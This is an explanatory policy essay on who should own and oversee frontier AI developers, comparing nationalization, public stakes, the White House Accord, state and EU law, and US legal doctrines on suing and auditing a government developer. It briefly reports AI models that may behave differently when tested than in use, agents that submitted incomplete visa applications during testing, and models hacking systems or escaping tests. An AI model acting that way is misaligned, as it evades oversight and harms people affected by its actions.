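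In August 2026 the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders proposed in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* that the two companies become fully public agencies if they fail financially. Their research teams would become something like national laboratories, overseen by Congress, which already manages about $200 billion of research and development. Their computing operations would become utilities with local or regional owners and regulated prices. The agencies could train only on properly licensed data, refuse advertising and give up the pursuit of AGI. Jacobin's *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) similarly argues that taxpayers should own the industry if they bail it out.

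The market has not rejected Anthropic so far, as its November listing showed. The plan would also put researchers on civil service pay, and Schneier and Sanders say that anyone unhappy with this can go elsewhere. If many did, the public would own a laboratory that had lost many of the people who made it valuable.

Ackerman would take AI companies into public ownership without paying their owners. After some readers mistook his October column for a bailout plan, Ackerman (2026) replied in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* that the question was one of sovereignty and that the government could use the Defense Production Act. He had described how this might work a year earlier, in Forever Wars' *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*. When the companies asked for a bailout, officials would declare AI essential to national security, as the companies themselves do, and set contract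 prices only just above confiscation. He acknowledged that the Youngstown ruling was an obstacle, as was Congress's decision to let the act's power to requisition property lapse in 1953. He suggested that Congress could restore that power, or that the threat of adding judges to the Supreme Court might persuade it to drop the precedent.

His method fits badly with his aim. He wants to rescue democracy from a small, powerful group, but he would rely on broad presidential powers, military control of data centres and pressure on the courts, which are among the few bodies that could hold the new owner to account.

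Other advocates would leave the companies in private ownership and create public alternatives. *Creating a Public Cloud through the Defense Production Act* (Dodge, 2024), a Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator paper, would use the same statute for a milder purpose, a public option for cloud computing. A few firms dominate the computing power on which AI depends, and a public supplier would compete with them and support research. In *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, Sanders and Schneier (2026) extend the idea to AI models, so that private developers would have to match a public baseline to win customers. Their example is Apertus, a language model that Swiss public servants and university researchers built with licensed data on public supercomputers. They admit that Apertus does not seriously compete with the leading models on performance.

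A public option gives people an alternative to private developers but no authority over them. It could help with high prices or careless handling of data, because customers could switch. It would do little about a dangerous frontier model, which can harm people who have never used it.

### The equity talks and the Intel precedent

The Trump administration came to the idea of public stakes through industrial policy. In August 2025 it converted federal grants to the chipmaker Intel into shares. CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that the government put in $8.9 billion for about 9.9 percent of the company and got no seat on the board. In *Automatic for the people?*, the Reuters columnist Mike Dolan estimated that the stake was worth about $50 billion by June 2026.

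Intel is good evidence that a government can profit from a stake, but it does little to show that a stake gives the public control. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* reports that Trump called for Intel's chief executive to resign days before he announced the deal. He could put that kind of pressure on a company without the government owning any of it.

In early June 2026, the news outlet NOTUS reported that officials had held preliminary talks with AI companies, including OpenAI, about voluntarily giving the government shares. The next day, Trump said that such an arrangement "almost becomes a partnership with the American public" and that his administration would look into it. In July, Deutscher (2026) covered reports that OpenAI could give the government a 5% stake. PYMNTS (2026) reported that Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a stake.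 When TIME asked Trump around the start of October whether he would take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, he answered, "I might."

Meanwhile, the government kept buying stakes in other firms. CBS News reported that the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, had counted 41 companies in which the government held stakes. Cato analyst Tad DeHaven said the administration had acquired these stakes without approval from Congress. In late November, Trump said he would have "loved" a stake in the chipmaker Nvidia but worried about legal problems, such as accusations of insider trading.

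Fortune reported that, as of June, the White House had not said how much of an AI developer it wanted to own or how it would use its stake. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick supported a sovereign wealth fund, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent preferred to put the equity into Trump Accounts, the government's investment accounts for children. Both proposals deal with the money, and neither would determine who could question a developer about its models.

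It is also unclear whether voters want public ownership of AI companies. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (Lichtenberg, 2026) mentions polls that showed growing unease about AI among Trump's supporters, but a voter who wants the state to restrain AI companies may not want it to invest in them.

### What each stake would let the state know, block and order

A stake gives the state only the rights its shares carry. The table therefore compares Sanders's plan and full ownership with the stake that OpenAI reportedly discussed, assuming that stake carried no votes.

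| Holding | Know | Block | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% without votes | Financial reports and some company records, but no right to see safety tests | Almost nothing | Nothing |
| 50% with votes and board seats | Whatever reaches the board | Mergers and other matters that need a vote | New managers or a new policy, but only with a majority on the board |
| Full ownership | Everything in the company's records | Any training run or release | Any lawful use of staff, money and computing power |

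A 5 percent stake would not even bring each citizen much money. OpenAI was seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion in the autumn, which would make the stake worth $70 billion. If the government paid out 5 percent of that, the annual rate in Sanders's bill, each American would get about $10 a year.

Sanders writes that the government could "block decisions that hurt our citizens", and half the votes at a shareholder meeting is enough to defeat a proposal. But most decisions about AI models never reach such a meeting. If a chief executive already has the authority to release a model and the board splits evenly on whether to stop it, the release goes ahead, because the public directors need a majority to overrule the managers. Abdul for Senate's *First, Do No Harm* (2026), a Senate campaign platform, avoids this problem by requiring that the public appoint or elect half of the directors plus one.

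In practice Sanders's commission might get its majority anyway. His op-ed promised the government "equal representation" on each board, but the bill tells the commission to fill as many seats as its shares allow. Many small shareholders never vote, so an owner with half the votes could often outvote all the others and choose the whole board. The bill could amount to a takeover of a company with scattered shareholders, even though half the shares would stay in private hands, but it could produce deadlock if the company had a few determined private owners.

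The bill also forbids the commission, even with a majority, to use its votes in any way that coordinates the competitive conduct of rival companies. When his office announced the bill in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, Sanders said that Americans must have the ability to "slow it down," but a joint pause in training might well break this rule. If so, the commission would own half of every large American developer but could slow one down only while its competitors carried on, unless Congress passed a law that bound them all.

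Full ownership would remove these obstacles inside the company. Officials could read any record and cancel any training run, though they would still have to judge models that may behave differently during tests than in use. Whether the public had gained control would depend on who could question the officials. Schneier and Nathan Sanders give that job to Congress. Ackerman, who has not worked out a full programme, does not say who should do it.

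### Dividends and conflicts of interest

Public ownership can give people a share of the profits without giving them a say in decisions. Alaska's oil fund, which Sanders cites as a precedent, paid each resident $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025, but the payments did not give anyone a vote on where to drill. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, suggests that small non-voting stakes could help AI companies through what he calls a "legitimacy crisis" by letting the companies show that they were giving something back. He counts this in favour of such stakes, but it gives supporters of democratic control a reason for suspicion, since people who receive a payment have not agreed to the risks that came with it. Sanders can answer that his own plan includes votes as well as money, but the 5 percent proposal has no such defence if it leaves the votes out.

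A more serious worry is that a state that profits from AI companies may regulate them less. Nathan Sanders and Schneier point to Norway, whose sovereign wealth fund owns large stakes in oil companies. They argue that these holdings have not made the companies greener and that the government's dependence on them has held back its climate policy. They suspect that AI billionaires are open to public stakes because they expect to gain more from favourable policies than they give up in shares. DeHaven compares a government with such stakes to a referee with a personal interest in the teams. Free-market and socialist critics share the concern. The American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* warns of perverse incentives once the government enters the boardroom, and the World Socialist Web Site (WSWS 2026) expects a state with half the shares to prop up the companies' valuations.

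Sanders's bill offers some protection against this. The commission would have to pursue public safety and worker welfare as well as financial solvency, and it could not use the fund to rescue a failing AI company. But the ban covers only the fund's money, so Congress could still pay for a rescue from general taxation. Congress would also have a strong reason to keep share prices high if voters came to expect the annual payments, which Sanders's office estimates at more than $1,000 each. A government could reduce the conflict by giving its shares to one body and its regulatory powers to another, though both bodies would still belong to a state that needed the money from the shares.

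The Norwegian example does not show that owning shares is the cause. Norway also taxes oil production heavily, and would depend on oil revenue even if it owned no oil companies. The remedy that Nathan Sanders and Schneier prefer, a tax on the energy that data centres use or on the output of AI models, has the same problem, because a treasury that relied on it would lose money whenever a regulator slowed the industry down. Shares probably make the temptation worse, because their price reflects profits expected many years ahead and can fall on the day a regulator announces a new rule. Managers of a public agency that sold no shares would not have to worry about a share price, but they would still have a budget and a reputation to defend.

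## The case for private developers under outside rules

A government that depends on AI companies for money may be slow to punish them, and some people conclude that it should not own them at all. They would keep developers private so that officials, courts and others could judge them from outside, but they disagree widely about how strict those outsiders should be.

### Distance between the developer and its judge

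Their central argument is that a developer should answer to somebody who did not make the decisions under review, because few people judge their own decisions harshly. When a private company trains a dangerous model, the officials who investigate usually had no part in training it. If the developer is part of the government, the ministers who could order an investigation may also have chosen the managers, approved the budget and told voters that the project was safe, so an honest inquiry could end their careers.

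If a government took over an AI developer, judges, legislators and state auditors could still be independent of the ministers running it. But most inspectors and prosecutors work for the executive branch, which would also be running the developer, so those independent officials would have less help finding out what had happened there.

In his R Street Institute essay, Thierer quotes the economist Alfred Kahn, who wrote in 1971 that a commission responsible for an industry's performance comes under pressure to protect the companies in it. The commission relies on those companies to deliver the service, and gradually comes to treat their interests as the public's. In the late 1970s President Jimmy Carter appointed Kahn to the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled airline routes and prices. Kahn decided that the airlines had so much influence over the board that only abolishing it would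 help consumers, and he worked with Congress to abolish it.

Private ownership does not guarantee an independent regulator either, since the airlines were private companies. Kahn argued that a regulator loses its independence when it is held responsible for the industry's success. A state that owned a developer would have that problem from the start, but so might an agency whose job was both to restrain American AI companies and to keep them ahead of China's.

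### Thierer, Sacks and Masnick

Thierer objects to both full government ownership and small public stakes because they replace competition with political decisions. Officials would have to choose which companies and technical approaches to support. He points out that a few years ago the public had never heard of some of today's leading developers, and a government that already owned their rivals might not have wanted them to succeed. He also expects companies to spend their effort on pleasing politicians, and cites OECD reports on political interference in state-owned firms. He thinks the United States would lose its lead over other countries under central direction.

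Thierer's argument about speech is the most relevant to accountability. The Trump administration has already used its special stake in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. Thierer fears that officials with similar power over an AI company would use it to influence what the company's models tell people. Voters and journalists increasingly rely on those models for information, so this influence could make them less able to judge the government.

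The steel plant shows that even a special share can give a government real power, although supporters of public ownership might be glad that it kept the plant open. Thierer's other main example supports his conclusion less well. He describes how Brendan Carr, the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, threatened broadcasters' licences because he disliked their coverage of the Iran war and late-night hosts' jokes. Carr could do this even though the government owned none of the broadcasters. The example therefore counts against licensing as much as against ownership, and it should worry anyone who wants a regulator to be able to block an AI model.

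Thierer also quotes David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, who warned that nationalization would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" already under way. Sacks told fellow conservatives to fear "Central Government AI", a system with even greater power over information, decisions and behaviour. For Sacks, the danger lies in combining a company's technology with a state's authority. That could also happen through contracts and private pressure, so private ownership alone would not prevent it.

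In Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026), Mike Masnick calls nationalization a terrible idea, but he is mostly angry about how the government might get its shares. News reports described OpenAI's proposed 5 percent stake as a way to give the public a dividend. Masnick thinks it looks more like "Donald Trump demanding a cut to avoid attacking these companies." He asks how the money would reach the public and who would bear the loss if AI shares fell. He also accuses technology investors of hypocrisy for denouncing the Biden administration's mild guidelines but keeping quiet about Trump's demands.

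If Masnick is right, a public stake could make a developer less accountable, since the company would in effect be paying officials to leave it alone. His evidence is circumstantial. According to the reports he quotes, OpenAI wanted to reduce political pressure in Washington, which is also the aim of ordinary lobbying. But a stake that a company negotiates privately with the president is open to this suspicion, unlike a tax passed by Congress.

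### Few rules or strict ones

Opponents of state ownership disagree widely about how AI should be regulated. Thierer, who worries more about what officials would do with power over AI, prefers broad taxes and laws that apply to every industry, such as those against fraud. He opposes special licences and compulsory reviews for AI because he thinks they protect established companies from new ones. Amodei is more worried about what companies would do under pressure from their competitors, and he wants a federal law that could block the release of a dangerous model.

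OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) takes a position between them. OpenAI accepts that elected governments should set the rules and proposes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal testing body, evaluate the most capable models before public release. Large developers would also have to hire an outside auditor every year, report serious incidents and protect employees who raise concerns. OpenAI does not want developers to receive a blanket exemption from lawsuits.

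The plan would give officials much better information, but CAISI could only recommend changes, not block a release. If it missed its deadline because it lacked staff or computers, the company could go ahead without penalty. A developer would have to publish the findings and explain its response, but it could still release a model that the government's experts considered dangerous. OpenAI also wants the federal law to override state laws on the same risks, so states could no longer make up for the plan's weaknesses.

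OpenAI has reportedly offered a 5 percent stake, so it does not fit neatly among the opponents of public shareholding. In its plan, however, it opposes letting the government make the company's decisions about releases.

### Who can question a private developer now

A private developer already answers to several outside bodies, each of which can examine different matters. Regulators enforce general laws on fraud, competition and data protection, as well as newer laws on AI. People who say a company has harmed them can sue it. Courts usually act after the harm is done, but they can make the company hand over internal documents that it would never have published. Lawsuits can also be expensive, even for a large developer. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries.

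Shareholders are becoming more important. SpaceX, which owns xAI, listed in June, and Anthropic followed in November, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, which has been listed for years. OpenAI is therefore the only one of the four leading American developers without publicly traded shares. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) reports that OpenAI may list as early as 2027.

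A company that sells shares to the public must describe the risks that matter to investors, and investors can sue if the description is misleading. In its prospectus, Anthropic warned that AI could behave unpredictably and develop faster than the means of overseeing it. The company had said similar things before, but a false statement in a prospectus has legal consequences that a false statement in a blog post may not. However, this duty exists to protect investors, so it does not require a company to disclose a danger to the public unless that danger also matters to investors.

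Many of Anthropic's largest owners also have no vote. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026) reports that Alphabet and Amazon together hold about two-thirds of its non-voting stock, worth some $308 billion at the offer price. They can still influence the company as investors and business partners, but they can't vote out its directors. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose against profit. In Delaware, where it is incorporated, only shareholders, and not the public meant to benefit, can sue directors for neglecting that purpose.

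AI companies have a strong reason to make their products reliable, because customers can leave. But customers have less reason to care about harm to other people. A bank that is pleased with its coding assistant may not ask whether the same model could help someone attack a power station.

Employees know more about a developer than anyone else could easily find out, and they are hard to replace. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave before Altman returned to the company in 2023. They had more power than the board, but they used it to overrule the directors whose job was to supervise him. Staff may also hesitate to criticise a company in which they own shares. The Paypers expected Anthropic's listing to make thousands of current and former employees millionaires on paper.

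Journalists' reporting can lead others to question a company, even though journalists cannot force it to answer. In October 2026 the New York Times reported that Anthropic's AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during testing. The tests took place between May and August, according to MeriTalk (2026). The head of Trump's new AI task force said officials had told the company to help the affected organisations fix their systems and to prevent a repeat.

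### The White House Accord

The most prominent American arrangement is also one of the weakest. On September 29, 2026, Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is Trump's preferred name for AI. It fits on one page, and The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its main promises. Each company agreed to:

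1. monitor its models during training and use, and make sure that they do not hack into other systems;
2. give an internal team the job of checking that this monitoring works;
3. hire an independent outside auditor or evaluator to check it too;
4. appoint an independent committee of its board to receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

After a meeting on December 3, the White House announced that the companies had agreed to have the internal team and outside auditor in place by December 31, and minimum standards for their controls by January 31, 2027. The companies made a weaker commitment on the board committees, which they "will aim to" have meet by the end of January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

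Under the Accord, a company's managers must explain themselves to a committee of the company's own board, which can question them using reports from an auditor the company has hired. The four promises do not require the company to send those reports to the government or publish them. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing, so two developers could pass audits that measured quite different things.

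Nobody can enforce the Accord itself. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive their customers, and it has treated broken privacy promises as deception, so it might penalize a developer for lying about having an auditor. But a company that openly withdrew from the Accord would probably face nothing worse than bad publicity and an angry president.

The June executive order is voluntary too. It provides for 30 days of government access before the developer shares a model with other trusted partners. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that a May draft had allowed up to 90 days and that some in the industry wanted 14.

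### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4 Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its vice chairs are FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson, the Pentagon's technology chief Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The task force adopted its charter on October 15, which began a 120-day work period (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Its report should therefore arrive around February 12, 2027.

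The task force's leaders told AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "a failure to take responsibility", and Clayton said that a developer is responsible if its product hacks a website. But the task force has no power to make rules, and it did not discuss any at its first meeting. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* reports that Clayton said the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with wrongdoing. Those agencies can act only where a company has broken an existing law, and no federal law specifically requires a developer to tell the government that its model has escaped a test.

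The task force is designing a system for developers to warn the government about breaches and hacks. The Hindustan Times reports that the task force's charter covers whether to make these warnings compulsory. The charter also covers the consequences of excessive regulation. Sacks is leading a study of the risks.

Kahn's concern applies here, because the same officials are supposed to promote the industry and police it. Trump set up the task force to keep America ahead in AI, and it reports to him and his chief of staff. In November the Justice Department announced its own task force to coordinate AI cases. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) says it also aims to protect American AI from misuse and support innovation. Its leaders can ask prosecutors to notify them before opening an AI investigation or bringing charges. Advance notice may prevent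 duplicated work, but it also gives political appointees an early chance to discourage a case against a favoured company.

### State and European law

Binding American rules on frontier developers come mainly from the states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois's SB 315 adds mandatory outside audits. OpenAI considers the three laws similar enough to serve as the basis for a federal law.

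These laws give officials and the public more information, but the company still decides whether to release a model. The penalties are also small for companies of this size. California can seek up to $1 million for a violation, and Anthropic took in about that much every 16 minutes in the first half of 2026, based on the revenue in its prospectus. A penalty might still matter if it led to lawsuits, lost customers or an investigation by other regulators.

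The European Union has stronger powers. Its AI Act covers general-purpose models sold in Europe, wherever the developer is based. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model itself and fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is greater. It can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. This is a form of release authority, but the Commission generally uses it after a model has gone on sale. It also applies only to the European market, so an American company could withdraw a model from Europe and keep using it at home.

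| Arrangement | Is it binding on developers? | Who enforces it? |
|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | No | Nobody, apart from each company's own board |
| June executive order | No, early access is voluntary | Nobody |
| Super Intelligence Force | No, it can only recommend rules | The FTC and Justice Department, under existing laws |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | California's attorney general |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Yes | Illinois state authorities |
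| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, from January 1, 2027 | New York's attorney general |
| EU AI Act | Yes, for models on the European market | The European Commission, through its AI Office |

### What the next Congress may do

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and will take control in January. The Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) lists the leading proposals, some of which have Republican support. They include federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation of frontier models and compulsory incident reports. Some members want certain companies to keep a "kill switch" to stop their systems after a breach. Most of these measures would make developers disclose more. Only the safety standards might stop a release, depending on how Congress wrote them.

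Other proposals would stop some development. Sanders, who also wants the public to own half of each large developer, has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence. Irreplaceable, a new campaign group modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s, wants to halt all frontier development. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, says a pause would give Congress time to write good laws.

None of this is law yet, and members disagree on whether a federal law should override state ones. Trump is a larger obstacle because he can veto any bill. The podcaster Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, counts at least 250 Democratic seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. If every Democrat voted for a bill, it would need four Republican senators to get past a filibuster. Overriding a veto would take 11 Republican senators and as many as 40 Republican representatives. Wiblin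 thinks narrower measures, such as better protection of model weights and perhaps whistleblower protections, could win that much support. Congress could also attach them to spending bills that the president would find hard to refuse.

Public opinion favours some action. In an AP-NORC poll in September, 64 percent of Americans said that AI was developing too fast. But people who agree with that may want anything from an annual audit to Sanders's ban.

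### Whether weak rules are a reason for a takeover

Critics of private ownership can fairly say that most of these forums depend on the companies they are supposed to judge. A developer decides what to test and, under the Accord, hires its own auditor. Its staff are usually the first to know when a model misbehaves. The task force's warning about delayed notification suggests that officials thought companies were telling them too little and too late. A state that owned the developer could read its records directly.

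Defenders of private ownership reply that a law could fix much of this without a takeover. Congress could set deadlines for reporting incidents, make auditors report to a regulator as well as to the company, place inspectors inside developers, and let an official stop a training run. Congress made similar changes after the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal in 2001. It created a board to inspect the auditors of listed companies and required independent directors to hire those auditors, while leaving the companies in private ownership. Clayton, who once chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, has himself mentioned its methods as a model for AI.

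The Enron reforms show that weak oversight can be made stricter, but they came only after thousands of people had lost their jobs and savings. They also did not stop banks from failing in 2008 after auditors had approved their accounts. AI could be harder to audit than finances. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports compulsory audits, told the Associated Press that oversight is getting harder as models grow more powerful, because it is harder to understand why they act as they do. Government managers would also have this difficulty.

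Congress may not pass stricter rules, since it has passed none so far and the companies have more money for lobbying every year. But a lawful takeover would probably need an act of Congress too, and a Congress that cannot agree to make companies report accidents may do no better at writing strict rules for the officials who replace their managers. If a president took control without Congress, developers would answer to an administration that has so far preferred to let them regulate themselves. The case for waiting is weakest if one company gets so far ahead that no regulator dares to stop it, because by then the government may depend on that company for the expertise to write the rules.

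## Whether law and legislatures would reach a government developer better

If Congress voted for a takeover, it would have to choose a legal form for the developer. The developer could become a public corporation or part of a government department, or it could remain a company working under contract or under temporary federal control. The choice matters because a body inside the United States government has duties that private companies do not have, such as respecting free speech and giving the public access to its records. It also has defences against lawsuits that private companies lack.

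### When the Constitution applies

Most constitutional rights in the United States protect people only from the government. If OpenAI closed the accounts of everyone who criticised the president, those customers might have a claim under their contracts, but not under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. They could bring a First Amendment claim against a government department that did the same. Courts therefore need a way to decide who counts as the government, which lawyers call the state action test.

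The Supreme Court applied the test to a corporation in *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995). Michael Lebron, an artist, wanted to put up a huge display in New York's Pennsylvania Station that attacked the Coors brewing company's support for right-wing causes. The railway company Amtrak refused to show it. When Lebron sued, Amtrak argued that it was a private company, because Congress had declared in the founding statute that Amtrak "will not be an agency or establishment of the United States Government." The Court held that a corporation is nevertheless part of the government, for the purposes of constitutional rights, if it meets three conditions:

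1. The government created it by a special law.
2. It exists to further the government's objectives.
3. The government keeps permanent authority to appoint a majority of its directors.

Congress could decide whether ordinary statutes treated Amtrak as an agency, but it could not exempt Amtrak from the Constitution by calling it private. Lebron still lost, because an appeals court later ruled that Amtrak could keep political advertising off that display.

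A developer that Congress set up as a permanent public corporation would meet all three conditions. A company in which the government held 5 percent of the shares would not, because the government could not choose most of the directors. Sanders's plan for the government to hold half the shares is harder to classify, because the government might control the board but private founders created the company. Government contracts don't make a company part of the government. In *Rendell-Baker v. Kohn* (1982), a private school received at least 90 percent of its budget from public funds, and the Supreme Court held that its dismissal of teachers was still a private act.

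Whether the government's control is permanent could matter a great deal in an emergency takeover. After the government took over Fannie Mae in 2008, a consultant, Caroline Herron, claimed that the company had ended her work because she reported mismanagement. In *Herron v. Fannie Mae* (2017), a federal appeals court rejected her First Amendment claim because the government's control was temporary, although it had already lasted nearly nine years. A president who took charge of an AI developer "for the duration of the crisis" might therefore leave its staff and users without constitutional rights against the company. They could still challenge an official who had ordered the company to silence them, if they could prove the order existed.

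Even where the Constitution applies, a successful claimant usually wins a court order to stop the conduct but no money. In *FDIC v. Meyer* (1994), the Supreme Court refused to let people sue federal agencies for damages over constitutional violations. Claimants must also show that the conduct affected them personally. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), lawyers and journalists could not challenge a surveillance law because they could not prove that the government was about to intercept their own conversations. Someone who suspected a government developer of searching chat records would have the same difficulty.

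Courts have also not settled whether the First Amendment would restrict a state-owned model's answers. Governments may express their own views, and in *Pleasant Grove City v. Summum* (2009) the Supreme Court held that a city could choose the monuments in its park because they were the city's own speech. Officials could argue that a government model's answers are government speech too. If judges agreed, officials could lawfully make the model favour their policies, which is what Thierer fears. A private developer has its own free-speech rights and can sue the government, as Anthropic did in 2026.

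### Records, auditors and Congress

Anyone may request a federal agency's records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) and sue if the agency refuses, but there is no such right against an ordinary private company. The act covers corporations that the government owns or controls as well as departments. Amtrak must comply in any year it receives a federal subsidy.

FOIA seldom covers records held by contractors. In *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), doctors sought the raw data from a government-funded diabetes study, and the Supreme Court ruled against them because private researchers held the data and no agency had obtained them. Temporary government control of a company did not lead to disclosure in *Judicial Watch v. Federal Housing Finance Agency* (2011). The agency in charge of Fannie Mae had legal custody of the company's files, but an appeals court held that the requested files were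 not agency records because no official had read or relied on them.

A developer fully covered by FOIA could still withhold a lot of information. The act exempts classified information, trade secrets that an agency obtained from others, and much of the advice that officials give one another before a decision. Judges can check whether an exemption applies, but in national security cases they usually accept the agency's sworn statement. Safety tests of a model with military uses would probably be classified, so the public might see less of them than it sees of a private developer's tests under California's SB 53.

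The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 would let people challenge some of a government developer's decisions. A court can cancel an agency's action if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious", which in practice forces officials to give reasons that fit the evidence. But people can challenge only a final action with legal consequences, and a decision to start training a model may not be one. The Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that the act does not cover the president, so if he personally decided to deploy a model, nobody could use the act to make him justify it.

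Government control of an AI developer would extend auditors' reach more than courts'. Most large federal bodies, including Amtrak and the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), have an inspector general who can demand documents and must report to Congress. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, can examine how agencies spend money and whether their programmes work. Both can also examine contractors, but mostly their work for the government. A minority government shareholding would not by itself let them examine a company's other business.

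These auditors are limited in the areas where a government would most want AI. The defence secretary can stop the Pentagon's inspector general from examining certain operations and intelligence matters, but must tell Congress. GAO cannot sue for records of activities that the president has designated as foreign intelligence. In 2002 a judge also dismissed *Walker v. Cheney*, GAO's lawsuit over Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force, because the head of GAO had not suffered the kind of injury that would allow him to sue.

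Congress could cut off a government developer's funding, a power it does not have over a private developer. The strength of that power would depend on where the money comes from. A laboratory that needed an annual appropriation would have to defend its plans to Congress every year. TVA pays for its power stations by selling electricity, so it doesn't need to ask Congress for that money each year. In *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. Community Financial Services Association* (2024), the Supreme Court confirmed that Congress may give an agency a standing source of funds. A public developer that sold AI subscriptions could easily earn enough to stop depending on the budget committees.

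Congress might find it harder to question a government developer, however. It can subpoena both company executives and officials, but only officials can refuse by citing executive privilege, the president's claim to keep certain communications confidential. In 2012 the House of Representatives held Attorney General Eric Holder in contempt for withholding documents about a gun-trafficking operation, over which President Obama had claimed privilege. The Justice Department declined to prosecute Holder, its own head. A company executive who defied a subpoena could not count on that protection. Congress can still impeach an official or refuse to confirm the next one, but convicting a cabinet member takes far more votes than holding a hearing.

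### Why the government is harder to sue

Nobody can sue the United States for damages unless Congress has consented, a rule known as sovereign immunity. The most important consent for injured people is the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946, which allows claims for death, injury or loss of property caused by a federal employee's negligence if a private person would be liable for the same conduct. A judge decides the case without a jury and cannot award punitive damages.

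A claimant against the United States has to prove that somebody was at fault, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Laird v. Nelms* (1972) that strict liability does not apply to the federal government. Under strict liability, a private company may have to pay for harm from a defective product or an unusually dangerous activity even if it was careful. The difference could decide many AI cases, because a model can cause harm that its makers neither intended nor understood, and a victim may never identify the employee who made the mistake.

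The act also has a large exception for discretionary functions, meaning decisions that involve judgment about public policy. In 1947 a cargo of ammonium nitrate fertiliser exploded in the harbour at Texas City and killed more than 500 people. The government had produced the fertiliser in its own plants to help feed countries under occupation. Victims argued that officials had been careless about how they bagged and labelled it. In *Dalehite v. United States* (1953), the Supreme Court rejected their claims by four votes to three because officials had made those choices in planning the programme. Congress voted the victims compensation two years later. Judges later used the exception to reject claims from people who had lived near nuclear tests.

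*Berkovitz v. United States* (1988) gives the modern test. A court first asks whether the official had any choice. If a statute or regulation required a specific step and the official skipped it, the exception does not apply. If the official had a choice, the court asks whether it was the kind that involves social, economic or political policy. Kevan Berkovitz caught polio from a vaccine as a baby. The Court let his claim proceed because his family alleged that officials had licensed the vaccine without test data the law required.

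Under this test, the government would almost certainly be immune from lawsuits over a decision to train a more dangerous model because China was catching up, but it could be sued for failing to run a safety evaluation that a regulation required. Detailed safety rules would therefore expose the government to lawsuits that vague duties of care would not, and the officials in charge of the developer might well write those rules.

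A public corporation can be much easier to sue than a government department. Congress allowed TVA to "sue and be sued" when it created the corporation, and later excluded it from the Tort Claims Act. In 2013 a boat hit a power line that TVA workers were raising from the Tennessee River, killing one man and seriously injuring another, Gary Thacker. The Supreme Court held unanimously in *Thacker v. Tennessee Valley Authority* (2019) that the discretionary function exception did not protect TVA. TVA was as liable for its commercial work as a private power company. It might have immunity for work that only governments do, but only if a lawsuit would gravely interfere with that work. So a state AI developer could be immune from suit over a mistake if it were a department, but face a large award for the same mistake if it were a public corporation.

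Criminal law has a similar gap. Prosecutors can charge a company but not the United States, so if the government were the developer, they would have to show that an individual official had committed a crime. No choice of legal form for the developer is likely to close this gap completely.

### Contractors and secrets

A government project would probably buy much of its technology from private suppliers, and these have a defence of their own. In 1983 David Boyle, a Marine helicopter co-pilot, drowned off the coast of Virginia after a crash. His father argued that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outward against the pressure of the water. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that a military supplier is not liable for a design defect under state law if:

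1. the government approved reasonably precise specifications;
2. the equipment met them;
3. the supplier warned the government of dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

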